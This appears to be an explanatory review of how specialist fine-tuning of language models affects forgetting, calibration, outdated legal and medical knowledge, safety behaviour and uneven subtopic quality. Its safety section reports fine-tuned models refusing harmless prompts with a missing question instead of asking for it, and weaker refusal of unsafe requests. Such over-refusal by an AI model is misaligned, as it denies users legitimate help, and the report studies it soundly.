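Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts from their training sets and lost almost no accuracy at the best stopping point. Filtering also prevented most of the drop in accuracy that came with longer training. Stopping early had much the same benefit, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then, but early stopping is harder when a team trains on many tasks with different best stopping points.

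Fine-tuning a model only on the facts it knows perfectly is a mistake. Copies fine-tuned on facts that the raw model got right with some prompts but not others scored 43.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for copies fine-tuned on the facts it knew best. Classifying the facts also takes a lot of computation, with more than 15 million model runs for this one dataset of short questions. Long answers may mix known and unknown facts, so they would need a different method.

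Filtering stops the model from learning the new facts, which may defeat the purpose of a specialist. Kaplan and colleagues instead keep the new facts and use a method called self-distillation. They fine-tune the model briefly on known facts, freeze a copy, and then train on the new facts while penalising the model for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Limiting changes to the weights, including with low-rank adaptation, protected the old facts much less.

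In a test on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection, accuracy on old facts fell 1.7 points from its peak with self-distillation, compared with 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning. Self-distillation also produced slightly better answers. If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, another option is to train only its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. This reduced the fall to 0.9 points but somewhat lowered answer quality. These results come from a model with 1.5 billion weights, so a specialist team would need to repeat the tests at the scale of its own model.

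### Training a model to abstain

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The results below are calculated from their published figures and cover training sets that were half known and half unknown facts, with training stopped at the best point.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
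| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Training taught the model to abstain more often. Wrong answers fell by more than half, but right answers also fell by about 7 per 100 questions. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, the score per 100 questions rises from −128 to −31. Declining every question would still be better, with a score of zero, because only 61.8 per cent of the answers the model gave were right and it needed 75 per cent to break even. High-stakes use would require a stricter threshold for answering.

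Letting models answer "not sure" can also help. *MedHallu* (2025) tests whether models can spot invented wrong answers to 10,000 medical questions. The "not sure" option improved their precision, but they still struggled with false answers close in meaning to the true ones.

### Sampling several answers

Asking a model the same question several times requires no further training, and disagreement among the answers is a useful warning. This works best for short factual questions and base models, where Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration. Professionals mostly use instruction-trained models that reason at length, and for those the share of matching answers is a less reliable estimate of the chance that an answer is correct. Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning can reduce medical hallucinations, but it may also make the remaining errors harder to detect.

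Hedna and colleagues point out two further limits. Each extra answer takes as much computation as the first, and a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. A false statement that recurs in the specialist corpus, or a treatment that has become outdated since the model was trained, can therefore pass this check with every answer in agreement.

### Recalibrating the confidence figures

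Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence to match how often it is right. Hedna and colleagues' method does this without being given the correct answers. The model answers a question and states its confidence, then a frozen copy judges whether that answer and several alternatives are true. If the stated confidence differs from the copy's judgement by more than one band, a small update moves the model's confidence closer to that judgement. On four models with 2 to 8 billion weights, this cut expected calibration error by 56 to 78 per cent, for example from 0.170 to 0.050 on Llama 3.2-3B. The tests covered school mathematics, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Recalibration could be harder in a specialist field if the frozen copy is also wrong about it.

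Better calibration may not make errors easier to find. The method in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* lowered the medical image model's ECE from 0.443 to 0.262, but its AUROC rose only from 0.49 to 0.55. The model's confidence fell overall, but it still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An abstention threshold would therefore discard right and wrong answers at almost the same rate.

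A correction can also become less reliable when training continues. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) compared saved versions of the same models, focusing on questions that one version got right and another got wrong. For an 8-billion-weight model on quiz questions, confidence estimated from repeated answers was almost as informative over the full set as an estimator trained on the later versions (AUROC 0.886 against 0.890). The gap was wider on questions where the model's knowledge had changed (0.760 against 0.825). Estimators trained only on earlier versions also did worse on those questions than the one trained on later versions, though training them on several versions at once helped.

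*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that even one pass of fine-tuning can considerably change a model's calibration and can change which confidence measure works best. A specialist team should therefore recalibrate each new version after merging and the last round of post-training, using questions from its own field with checked answers.

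## Tracking knowledge drift

A model's answers can go out of date or get worse without any drop in its confidence. Knowledge drift has at least three causes, and each needs its own test and remedy.

One is overwriting, in which training changes the model's answer even though the facts haven't changed. In the experiment with invented places described earlier, teaching a model that "Bergadena" was in Greece made it more likely to say that Milan was in Greece too.

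The field can also change after a team has collected its corpus. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai woman who died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary. Her sister claimed the lump sum from her social security pension, but the Supreme Court refused in 2014 because the statute didn't list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model trained only on text from before the amendment would still give the outdated answer that a sister can't claim the money.

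Finally, a corpus that spans decades may contain more statements of an old rule than of its replacement. From 1941, Thailand's Bankruptcy Act protected people who had bought property in good faith before the bankruptcy petition, even if a court revoked the sale under either of two other sections. In 1999 an amendment removed this protection for sales revoked under one of those sections. If courts had restated the rule equally often every year, about 68 per cent of the restatements up to 2026 would give the old version. Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, so the model may be more likely to give the old rule, even though the corpus includes 27 years of restatements of the new one.

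### Counting answers gained and lost

To detect overwriting, a team can give the starting model and the specialist the same questions and compare them answer by answer. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that average accuracy is a poor substitute, because learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. This invented example covers 1,000 questions with four options each:

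| | Right after training | Wrong after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Wrong before training | 110 | 190 | 300 |
| Total | 710 | 290 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 70 to 71 per cent, which looks like stability, yet 210 answers have changed between right and wrong.

Some of those changes are luck. If a model guesses among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of questions it gets right by luck before training is (1 − a_before)/(k − 1), where a is its accuracy. Harmon and colleagues multiply this by the error rate after training:

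$$\text{losses expected by chance} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

In the example, the 300 wrong answers imply about 100 lucky ones, of which 29 per cent, or 29, would be lost by chance. Subtracting those 29 leaves 71 real losses.

This correction is probably too small. It assumes that the model does as well on those 100 questions after training as on any others, but a model that guessed before will often guess again. If it guessed on all 100 again, it would get about 75 wrong, which would explain most of the losses. A team can check this by running the starting model twice, with the options in a different order the second time, and counting how many answers change without any training.

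Harmon and colleagues applied their method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, including versions of Qwen2.5 further pre-trained on programming or mathematics. These specialists lost a small to moderate share of their earlier answers across most kinds of knowledge and gained few outside their field. The mathematics models lost considerably more than the programming ones, and larger models lost slightly less.

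Some of the knowledge that seems lost may still be in the weights. When asked about an American president, a programming model might reply and then add computer code. The answer was sometimes inside the code, where the marking software could miss it. Merging wasn't a reliable fix here, because mixing even a little of the starting model into the 7-billion-weight programming specialist made the specialist worse, unlike in the German medical and financial experiments described earlier.

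### Changes that knowledge tests miss

Users also depend on how a model behaves. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, assembled 28 existing benchmarks to measure changes in three groups of abilities:

| Group | Meaning | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do with an ideal prompt | Knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied text, avoiding invented claims, and coping with rewording, new topics and other languages |
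| WILL | What it does by default | Answering or refusing, how much of the needed information it gives, length and style |
| HOW | How it carries out instructions | Following rules and formats, using tools, remembering earlier turns, handling long documents, citing sources |

Thede and colleagues adapted some of the benchmarks by rewording questions, requiring answers in a strict data format, and cutting off the end of some prompts so that the question was missing. They report each result as a percentage change from the starting model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10 per cent. They call a fall of 10 to 20 per cent major and anything worse catastrophic. A language model judged the responses for 14 of the 52 measures, and the changes varied little when other models did the judging.

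Thede and colleagues adapted each of seven instruction-following models separately to law and to medicine. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 80 billion weights. The researchers used 60,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, half from the target field, and 126,000 pairs for preference training, 40 per cent from the target field. The legal material covered case law, summaries and questions about documents. The medical examples included study flashcards and questions about health advice, and the medical preference pairs compared replies to patients' questions. The study did not include further pre-training, so the results concern the stage that usually follows it.

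Supervised fine-tuning did far more damage than preference training. When Thede and colleagues gave both methods the same amount and mixture of data and the same learning rate, scores fell by an average of 12.66 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 2.71 per cent after preference training. They also found large losses in their main experiments, where they fine-tuned at 10⁻⁶, the low rate that Lin, Wang and colleagues recommend, which suggests that high learning rates do not fully explain the damage.

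On LegalBench, the seven models gained an average of 4.3 per cent from preference training and 2.3 per cent from supervised fine-tuning, so preference training didn't protect them simply by teaching them less. The comparison isn't decisive, since the same learning rate may not suit both methods. Some of the authors also work for Thomson Reuters, which chose preference training for Thomson.

The model family made a large difference. These are the percentage changes after supervised fine-tuning on legal data, averaged over the models in each family:

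| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills (CAN) | Little change | −4.3 | −11.3 |
| Needed information included (WILL) | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Length of answers (WILL) | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis (WILL) | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| Following instructions (HOW) | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |

After legal training, Qwen's 80-billion-weight model scored 0.4 per cent higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7 per cent higher on following instructions, but 16.4 per cent lower on tests in other languages. The Llama models' performance in other languages fell by 29.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. In all three model families, citations became 4.6 to 8.2 per cent less likely to point to the right source.

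A lawyer may welcome shorter answers without emojis, but probably not answers that leave out needed information. When Thede and colleagues added preference training after supervised fine-tuning, the Llama models' coverage recovered and ended 4.8 per cent above that of the starting models. Replacing the legal examples with general ones did not consistently help, so the damage seems to come more from the fine-tuning than from the choice of field.

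### Outdated answers in law and medicine

Legal archives contain much old law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the statutes cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the law in force on 1 September 2026. In 50.7 per cent of the decisions, lawmakers had since amended or repealed at least some of the law the court relied on. The share was 67.1 per cent for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3 per cent for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016. The audit counted decisions rather than statements in a model's training text, so it doesn't measure how strongly a model would learn the old law.

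To measure the harm, they gave 13 open-weight models questions from 1,670 decided cases and the statute sections the court had applied. The models answered each question twice, once with the text in force on the day of the decision and once with today's text. A panel of language models marked the answers out of 10, using the Thai bar examination's marking scheme.

| What had happened to the law | Points lost by using today's text |
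|---|---|
| No change | 0.01 |
| Amended, all cases | 0.25 |
| Amended in wording only | None |
| Amended so that the rule changed | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 0.79 |

One change of wording replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a section on dividing marital property, but the half shares stayed the same. Checking whether the model cited the right section number detected few of the errors on amended law, because a section can change while keeping its number. The experiment applies new law to old cases, whereas a user is more likely to get old law applied to a new case, and the size of the loss could be different there.

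In medicine, *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight popular models on 512 questions whose answers had changed over the years. The models matched the outdated answers better than the current ones, and their explanations often cited reviews that were many years old. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about an earlier version of a guideline was only 25 to 54 per cent of accuracy on the current version. These results seem opposed, but both could be right. A model may repeat an old conclusion and still be unable to match it to the right year's guideline if it learned the statements without their dates.

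A model may fail to update its advice even when it is shown the new guideline. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) uses three versions of each task. In the first, the model receives an earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, with the year of each, and has to revise the advice. In the second it receives only the earlier recommendation, and in the third it receives neither. A team can use the same design to check whether its model lacks the new knowledge, repeats an old recommendation when a user mentions it, or fails to apply new evidence it is given.

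Benchmarks also go out of date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had built a benchmark based on the Thai statutes of 2024. Two years later, 2.3 per cent of its citations no longer matched the law, including one on the minimum age for marriage. A model that had learned the new age could lose marks for giving it. None of the 53 legal benchmarks they examined grades a model on which version of the law it used.

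### Keeping answers current

Repeating the further pre-training at intervals updates the model with newer text. In the survey *Beyond Static Models*, Chen and colleagues point out that retraining from scratch is too expensive to do often, and that further pre-training is more practical. *TiC-LM* (2025) tested such updates on snapshots of the web from different dates and found that continued training with some older text replayed could come close to full retraining at much lower cost.

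Even so, updates take time. Chen and colleagues took three months to get from their first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to Thomson, though they expect later versions to take less. Each update can also change answers it wasn't meant to change, so the team has to compare the new and previous versions question by question. And a year's new judgments barely change the proportion of old to recent material in an archive that covers decades.

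Dating the documents addresses that imbalance. If every judgment carries its date and every statute carries the dates it was in force, the model can learn which rule applied in which year, not just which rule is most common. Each passage has to keep its date when the team cuts long documents into blocks. The user's question also needs a date, or the model may answer with a different version of the rule from the one the user wants.

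A judgment's date doesn't show whether a later court has overruled it, and language models are an unreliable way to add that information. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested whether models could identify the earlier cases that a judgment overruled, using 236 items. Some models named only one of several overruled cases, some picked a case the judgment only mentioned, and some named a case that did not appear in the judgment. Records that legal editors maintain are a safer source.

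A team can also correct the old text. Alibaba's corrections to its industrial corpus, described earlier, included replacing references to superseded standards. This suits manuals and buying guides, which are supposed to be current, but it would spoil a court judgment, because the judge's reasoning only makes sense under the law of the time.

For facts that change often, retrieval is usually the best option. In the Thai study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues let models search either today's statutes or those in force on the date of the case. Searching the dated statutes raised scores by an average of 0.11 points where the law had been amended and 0.47 where it had been repealed. One model that searched often gained 1.51 points on repealed law. Models that rarely searched, including three of the four built on ThaiLLM-8B, a Qwen model with further pre-training in Thai, gained nothing.

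Alibaba's model learns technical terms, units and common engineering relationships in training, while current records determine whether a particular product meets a buyer's requirements. The proposed system marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown. If a certificate has expired, the requirement counts as unknown, and the system must search again, ask the buyer or decline to recommend the product. Alibaba's published tests cover how well the model interprets requests, but not whether this final check works.

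### Loss of safety behaviour

Training can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests or question false premises. Chen and colleagues tested Thomson for this at three points: the Qwen starting model, Snowdon (the version after the change of political values) and the finished model.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
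| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Average | 71.4 | 68.7 | 83.6 |

The political neutrality score nearly doubled, which raised the average by 12 points even though the other two scores fell. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the model had become safer in general.

The robustness score covers two legal tasks. The larger has 1,616 items based on 401 scenarios involving overruled cases. The user tells the model to draft a passage that relies on one of these cases, such as a paragraph with citations to paste into a legal argument. The model passes if it recognises that the case has been overruled and either declines or explains in the draft why the user can't rely on it.

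The other task has 144 legal questions with important facts missing. In one, a goat has injured two farmhands, but the question doesn't say which state's law applies or who owns the goat. The score is

$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

where P is the share of the facts the model asks for that really are missing, and R is the share of the missing facts that it identifies. A model that identifies both missing facts and asks for two unnecessary ones scores 0.83. A model that identifies only one and asks for nothing else scores 0.56. Every question in the set lacks something, so the test can't show how often a model asks for more information when it already has enough.

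Thomson's fall from 66.7 to 60.3 could come from either legal task. The small Thomson model improved from 48.7 to 56.3, so the loss isn't inevitable. Chen and colleagues used CapTrack to watch for forgetting during development, but CapTrack didn't include either task. A team that relies on a general set of tests can therefore miss a decline in the behaviour its users need most.

The adversarial tests consist of 11,167 misleading, privacy-sensitive or harmful prompts. With reasoning switched on, the failure rate rose from 4.1 per cent for Qwen to 6.7 per cent for Thomson. The pass rate fell most in information reliability, from 94.7 to 89.8 per cent. This category covers invented facts, unverifiable claims and too much trust in what the user says. The pass rate for protecting private information stayed at 99.0 per cent, and the handling of harmless requests that sound dangerous hardly changed.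 Another language model graded all the answers, without a check against human judgement. Because the prompts were fixed in advance, the results are weak evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who adapts to its replies.

CapTrack shows similar losses in other models. After preference training on legal data, the score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 1.1 per cent in the Qwen family and 7.1 per cent in the Llama family. Supervised fine-tuning instead made the Gemma and Llama models refuse more often when a prompt's question was cut off, so their scores for responding to such prompts fell by 54.9 per cent and 17.5 per cent respectively. Refusing may be safer than guessing what the user wanted, but asking for the missing question would be more helpful than either.

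Thede and colleagues found the same overall pattern in their medical models, but the refusal figures they discuss are for law, so a hospital can't assume they apply to a medical model. It could adapt Thomson's drafting task by asking the model for a treatment plan based on a recommendation that a guideline committee has withdrawn, then checking whether the response flags the problem.

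## Measuring uneven quality across subtopics

Geoscience training raised GeoGalactica's score on China's postgraduate entrance exam from 41.2 to 46.6 per cent but lowered its score on the Advanced Placement school questions from 38.5 to 36.9 per cent. Galpaca, which had only general instruction tuning, scored 44.1 per cent on the school questions.

Lin and colleagues blame the fall on the lack of basic material in research papers. But Galpaca did better without any added geoscience training, so Galactica's weights must already have held a good deal of basic knowledge. GeoGalactica also had general instruction tuning, so its geoscience training must have overwritten some of that knowledge or made it harder to bring out.

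The changes from Galactica are also less certain than they look. The gain on the entrance exam is about ten questions out of 183, and the loss on the school exam is about 22 out of 1,395. If we treat the scores as independent, each change is about one standard error, so both could be due to chance. Galpaca's lead over GeoGalactica is nearly four standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

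### A check against other subjects

Lin and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Five subjects have both a school and a college version. If training on papers weakens basic knowledge, the school scores should fall while the college scores hold steady or rise.

| Subject | School level, before | School level, after | College level, before | College level, after |
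|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 56.1 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Chemistry | 39.9 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Computer science | 48.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 40.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.6 | 31.1 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Physics | 36.4 | 29.8 | 33.3 | 28.4 |

Only chemistry fits the explanation. Mathematics and computer science moved the opposite way, and physics fell at both levels. The score for school geography, probably the MMLU subject closest to the Advanced Placement questions, rose from 54.0 to 58.1. These results test the explanation only indirectly, but they give it little support.

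Lin and colleagues suggest reasons for several of the gains, connecting the rise in algebra with papers on mathematical geology and the rise in history with the part geoscience has played in past discoveries. World history rose from 45.6 to 62.0 and American history from 35.2 to 43.6, but European history fell from 60.6 to 53.3, which the same reasoning wouldn't predict.

If all ten geoscientists rated every answer from 1 to 3, GeoGalactica averaged 1.73 for correctness on beginner questions, 1.69 on intermediate ones and 2.08 on advanced ones. Four of the five rival chatbots also scored highest on the advanced questions, so the pattern may reflect the questions rather than a weakness on basics. A beginner question such as how many continents there are has a definite answer, whereas a question about how the dinosaurs became extinct leaves more room for a plausible reply. Galactica itself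 wasn't in this comparison, so the ratings can't show what the further training changed.

### How many questions a subtopic needs

For a score p on n questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 50 per cent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. MMLU has 100 questions on abstract algebra, where GeoGalactica scored 30 per cent and Galactica 25. The margin on the difference is wider, about 12 points, because chance affects both scores. Further pre-training could therefore have lowered the model's ability in algebra by as much as 7 points or raised it by as much as 17.

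To find out how many questions it needs, a team has to choose the smallest difference d that it wants to detect. If each model answers its own separate sample, the number of questions per model is about

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. At 50 per cent accuracy, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 1,570 questions for each model, and few subtopics have that many.

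A paired comparison needs fewer because both models face the same easy and hard questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. If g is the share of questions gained after training and l is the share lost, then

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{g+l-(g-l)^2}{(g-l)^2}$$

Suppose further pre-training changes 12.5 per cent of the model's answers from wrong to right and 7.5 per cent from right to wrong, a net improvement of 5 points. About 620 questions are enough to detect it. If the figures are 7.5 and 2.5 per cent, the net improvement is the same, but just over 300 questions are enough.

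Pairing doesn't make the algebra result convincing, though. In the most favourable case, GeoGalactica gained five correct answers and lost none. Five changes would all go in the same direction by luck one time in 16, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way.

If 57 subjects were tested and none had really changed, about three would still show a statistically significant change at the 95 per cent level by chance. Of GeoGalactica's 57 subjects, only world history shows a change of more than twice its standard error, again treating the scores as independent. World history also had the biggest rise, and the biggest of many noisy changes usually overstates the real change.

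Larger test collections can have the same weakness. Learned Hands, which counts towards Thomson's legal reasoning score, asks whether a post from an online advice forum concerns a given type of legal problem. It has 4,494 items on housing and 56 on education. At 50 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is 1.5 percentage points for housing and 13 for education. Chen and colleagues average the 16 categories equally, so education counts as much as housing. Weighting by the number of items would give a steadier average, but housing would then account for 40 per cent of it.

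An overall average can hide a serious weakness. If a model gets 92 per cent right on nine tenths of the questions and 60 per cent on the rest, its average is

$$0.9 \times 92 + 0.1 \times 60 = 88.8$$

Suppose one model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly in a subtopic that makes up a tenth of a test, and 92 per cent correctly elsewhere. Its overall score would be 88.8 per cent, the same as that of a model that scores 88.8 per cent in every subtopic. But a user who works only in the weak subtopic would get wrong answers 40 per cent of the time from the first model and about 11 per cent of the time from the second. Reporting a separate score for that subtopic would show the difference, but a 1,000-question test would include only 100 questions on it, so the score would be uncertain by about 10 points.

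### Differences between courts and places

Dahl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked general models questions about American federal cases, such as which court decided a case or whether it upheld the lower court's decision. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) puts the overall rate of false answers at 58 per cent for GPT-4 and 88 per cent for Llama 2. The models did best on cases from the Supreme Court, worse on those from the appeal courts and worst on those from the district courts, where most cases begin. Dahl and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what most litigants need, since they never appear before the Supreme Court.

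According to the summary in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), the models also did best on appeal courts whose areas include California, New York and parts of the north-east, and tended to do worse on those in the centre of the country. They made fewer errors about prominent cases.

Those models are obsolete, but newer ones still invent citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations didn't fall consistently. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. These results don't cover differences between levels of court, so it is uncertain how far that pattern persists.

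*Place Matters* (2025) found systematic differences between three populous places in how often models made up law. Answers that mentioned Australia's Fair Work Act, a national employment law, had a combined hallucination rate of 39.4 per cent. The study suggests that smaller jurisdictions could fare worse because less has been written online about their laws, but this is untested because the training data wasn't available.

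*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) shows that a model may infer which country's law applies from the language of the question, and then give a fluent answer about the wrong institutions. A test whose questions always name the country would miss this failure.

### Differences between medical specialties

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) gave models up to 12 turns to question a simulated patient and found that performance often varied at least as much across medical specialties as between model families. Models that were better at conducting the conversation still had wide gaps between specialties.

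*Hx2Dx* (2026) also tests diagnosis through conversation, using 1,000 cases. On average, the seven models gave an at least partly correct diagnosis in about 36 per cent of cases in each of the three largest specialties (infectious diseases, oncology and haematology), and in 26.9 per cent of cases in lung medicine. Lung medicine had only 55 cases, so the margin of error for a single model is about 12 percentage points. Averaging seven models removes only part of that uncertainty, since they all faced the same cases. The strongest evidence that the lung cases were hard is that six of the seven models scored below 35 per cent on them.

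Other tests rank the specialties differently. Neurology scored highest in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), at 0.949, while internal medicine scored 0.665 and radiology 0.646. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), where physicians rated answers to crowdsourced cases, neurology was among the three lowest specialties, along with dermatology and, again, internal medicine. The two studies used different cases, models and scoring, so a hospital can't tell which specialties a model is weak in from a published ranking.

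Whether specialist training evens out these differences is unclear. *MEDSYN* (2026) found that medical models averaged 64.1 per cent in cardiology and respiratory medicine, compared with 60.0 for commercial general models and 46.2 for open general models about ten times their size. But in *LiveMedBench* (2026), medical models were the weakest group. All the models in that test tended to do better in emergency medicine and digestive diseases than in allergy, dentistry or children's surgery. Neither result comes from comparing each medical model with the model it was trained from. A specialty score also combines common and rare diseases, so a clinic that treats rare ones needs a separate set of questions about them.

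### Thomson's scores by category

Chen and colleagues' scores by category show how much of Thomson's improvement over Qwen was already present in Snowdon, before the specialist training.

| Category | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| Legal summarisation | 82.5 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| Contract understanding | 68.4 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
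| Questions about supplied legal documents | 74.1 | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Harvey's long legal assignments | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

Of the 22.3-point improvement on long documents, 21.6 points were there before Thomson's makers added any specialist text. Changing a model's political values seems unlikely to teach it to handle long documents. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8 on the same category, so the large model's 53.0 may be due more to trouble with the test set-up than to a lack of ability. The small Thomson model gained only 0.3 points.

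About two-thirds of the gain in legal reasoning also came before the specialist training. The later stages, of which further pre-training was only one, contributed more to the gains on Harvey's assignments and the questions about supplied documents. Snowdon scored below Qwen on both, while Thomson scored well above Qwen.

The legal reasoning score is itself an average of 12 tests. On 608 American bar exam questions, the score rose from 86.8 to 90.8. On 619 English-language questions from law-school exams, mostly on Swiss law, it fell from 83.5 to 82.9. The second result would be more useful to a law firm in Zurich than the category average.

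The fall in coding comes largely from Terminal-Bench, a test of 89 command-line tasks, where the score dropped from 54.0 to 48.3. That difference is about five tasks and could be due to chance. On SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 software problems, the score only fell from 33.8 to 33.2. The loss may still be real, since the small model also did worse on Terminal-Bench and preference training lowered coding scores on a separate set of tests. Most of the drop in the coding category had already happened in Snowdon.

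### Where the unevenness comes from

The most obvious possible explanation for uneven quality is the amount of training text on each subject. During Thomson's preference training, Chen and colleagues tried many data mixtures and compared each collection's share with the resulting scores. A larger share of synthetic document-review examples went with better scores on document tasks (a correlation of 0.68). However, the published charts show only the collection most strongly correlated with each test, and picking the strongest of many correlations exaggerates it. In one chart, contract understanding gets worse as the share of a legal dictionary rises from zero to 0.1% (a correlation of −0.51), which is difficult to accept as cause and effect. The experiment also varied the preference data rather than the specialist corpus, so it can't show how much that corpus matters.

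The type of document matters as well as its subject. When researchers added reading exercises to LLaMA-7B's training documents, as described earlier, scores rose in all three fields, although the facts in the documents stayed the same. Medical models trained mainly on research articles did worse on clinical notes, which also suggests that document type matters.

The format of a test can make a model appear weak in a subtopic where it isn't. ChatGPT scored 20.0 per cent on the Advanced Placement questions, the same figure Lin and colleagues give for random guessing, yet their geoscientists rated it the best of six models on beginner questions. The low score is more likely due to a problem with the prompts or the marking than to a lack of knowledge of school geography. Similarly, Qwen scored about 40 per cent on ContractScrub, a contract test, but 52.9 per cent when it wrote three answers and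 combined them. Much of the ability was already present in the starting model, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that training added knowledge about contracts.

Length limits can have a similar effect. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) had models write templates listing the information a specialist needs about a patient. With no length limit, the templates covered 97.4 per cent of the expected items in kidney medicine and 61.5 per cent in psychiatry. The researchers then cut each template to the number of items in the original, keeping those the model ranked as most important. The best specialties retained about 70 per cent, and psychiatry fell below 45 per cent. Some of the gap therefore came from how the models ranked the items.

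Finally, the starting model may already have learned much more about one part of the field than another. Dahl and colleagues' results on prominent cases fit this explanation, and so does the German medical work, where Doll and colleagues got their largest gains from the model with the lowest initial score. That model was also the smallest, so its size could also explain the gains. If the original training data is public, a team could separate the effects of prior learning and size by estimating how often each subtopic appears in that data and comparing gains across subtopics within a single model.

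### Improving the weak areas

Before changing the corpus, a team should test the weak area with more than one question format. Chen and colleagues did this in their trials on small models, scoring some tests by exact match, by which option the model gave the highest probability, and by extracting an answer after step-by-step reasoning. Comparing the options' probabilities gave the least noisy results, particularly for models that had become worse at following instructions. If a weakness disappears when the format changes, the remedy is better fine-tuning or a better prompt, and adding documents would be wasted effort.

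If the weakness remains, the team can add the kind of text the corpus lacks. For GeoGalactica, this would be textbooks and teaching material, or papers rewritten as lessons. To test Lin and colleagues' explanation properly, the team could train two copies of the model for the same number of tokens, one on papers alone and one with some of the papers replaced by teaching material, and compare their answers to the school questions.

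The choice of target also affects which areas improve. When Chen and colleagues searched for the best mixture of preference data, they maximised a geometric mean of the test scores:

$$f=\left(\prod_{q=1}^{Q}s_q\right)^{1/Q}$$

Here s_q is the score on test q, put on a common positive scale, and Q is the number of tests. If two tests have scores of 90 and 40, their ordinary average is 65 and their geometric mean is 60. Adding five points to either score raises the ordinary average by 2.5. The geometric mean rises by 3.6 if the points go to the weaker test but only 1.6 if they go to the stronger one, so the search favours mixtures that improve weaker areas. The mixture it found also had the highest ordinary average, so giving more weight to weak tests didn't lower overall performance. But the geometric mean protects only areas that have their own test. If tenancy law makes up a small part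 of a general legal test, the search can still select a mixture that does poorly on it.

Experts can help fill such gaps. Chen and colleagues compared questions that lawyers and other professionals wrote for them with public training data, and found that the experts' questions clustered where the public data was sparse. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small and a large model on these questions, with marking criteria for each type of task. On a test of questions from the same programme, the small model's score rose from 82.6 to 90.2 and the large model's from 86.7 to 89.2. Since the training and test questions were of the same kind, these gains don't show that the models improved in areas the experts hadn't covered.

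Some subtopics will never have enough text for training or enough questions for a precise score. The law of a small jurisdiction, for example, may fill only a few hundred documents. For such subtopics, retrieval from the available documents is safer than more training, and a specialist can check every answer in a small test by hand to learn at least what kind of mistakes the model makes.

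## Testing before release and monitoring in use

Before releasing a specialist model, a team has to decide which jobs the model will do, who will use it and what harm a mistake would cause. Some errors that are acceptable in a tool that sorts contracts for a lawyer to read would be unacceptable in advice sent straight to a client.

Testers need to compare the specialist with both its starting model and a current general model on each job. The first comparison shows what the further training added, but only if both models get equally good prompts, as Jeong and colleagues' medical results made clear. The second shows whether users would do better with a model they can already buy.

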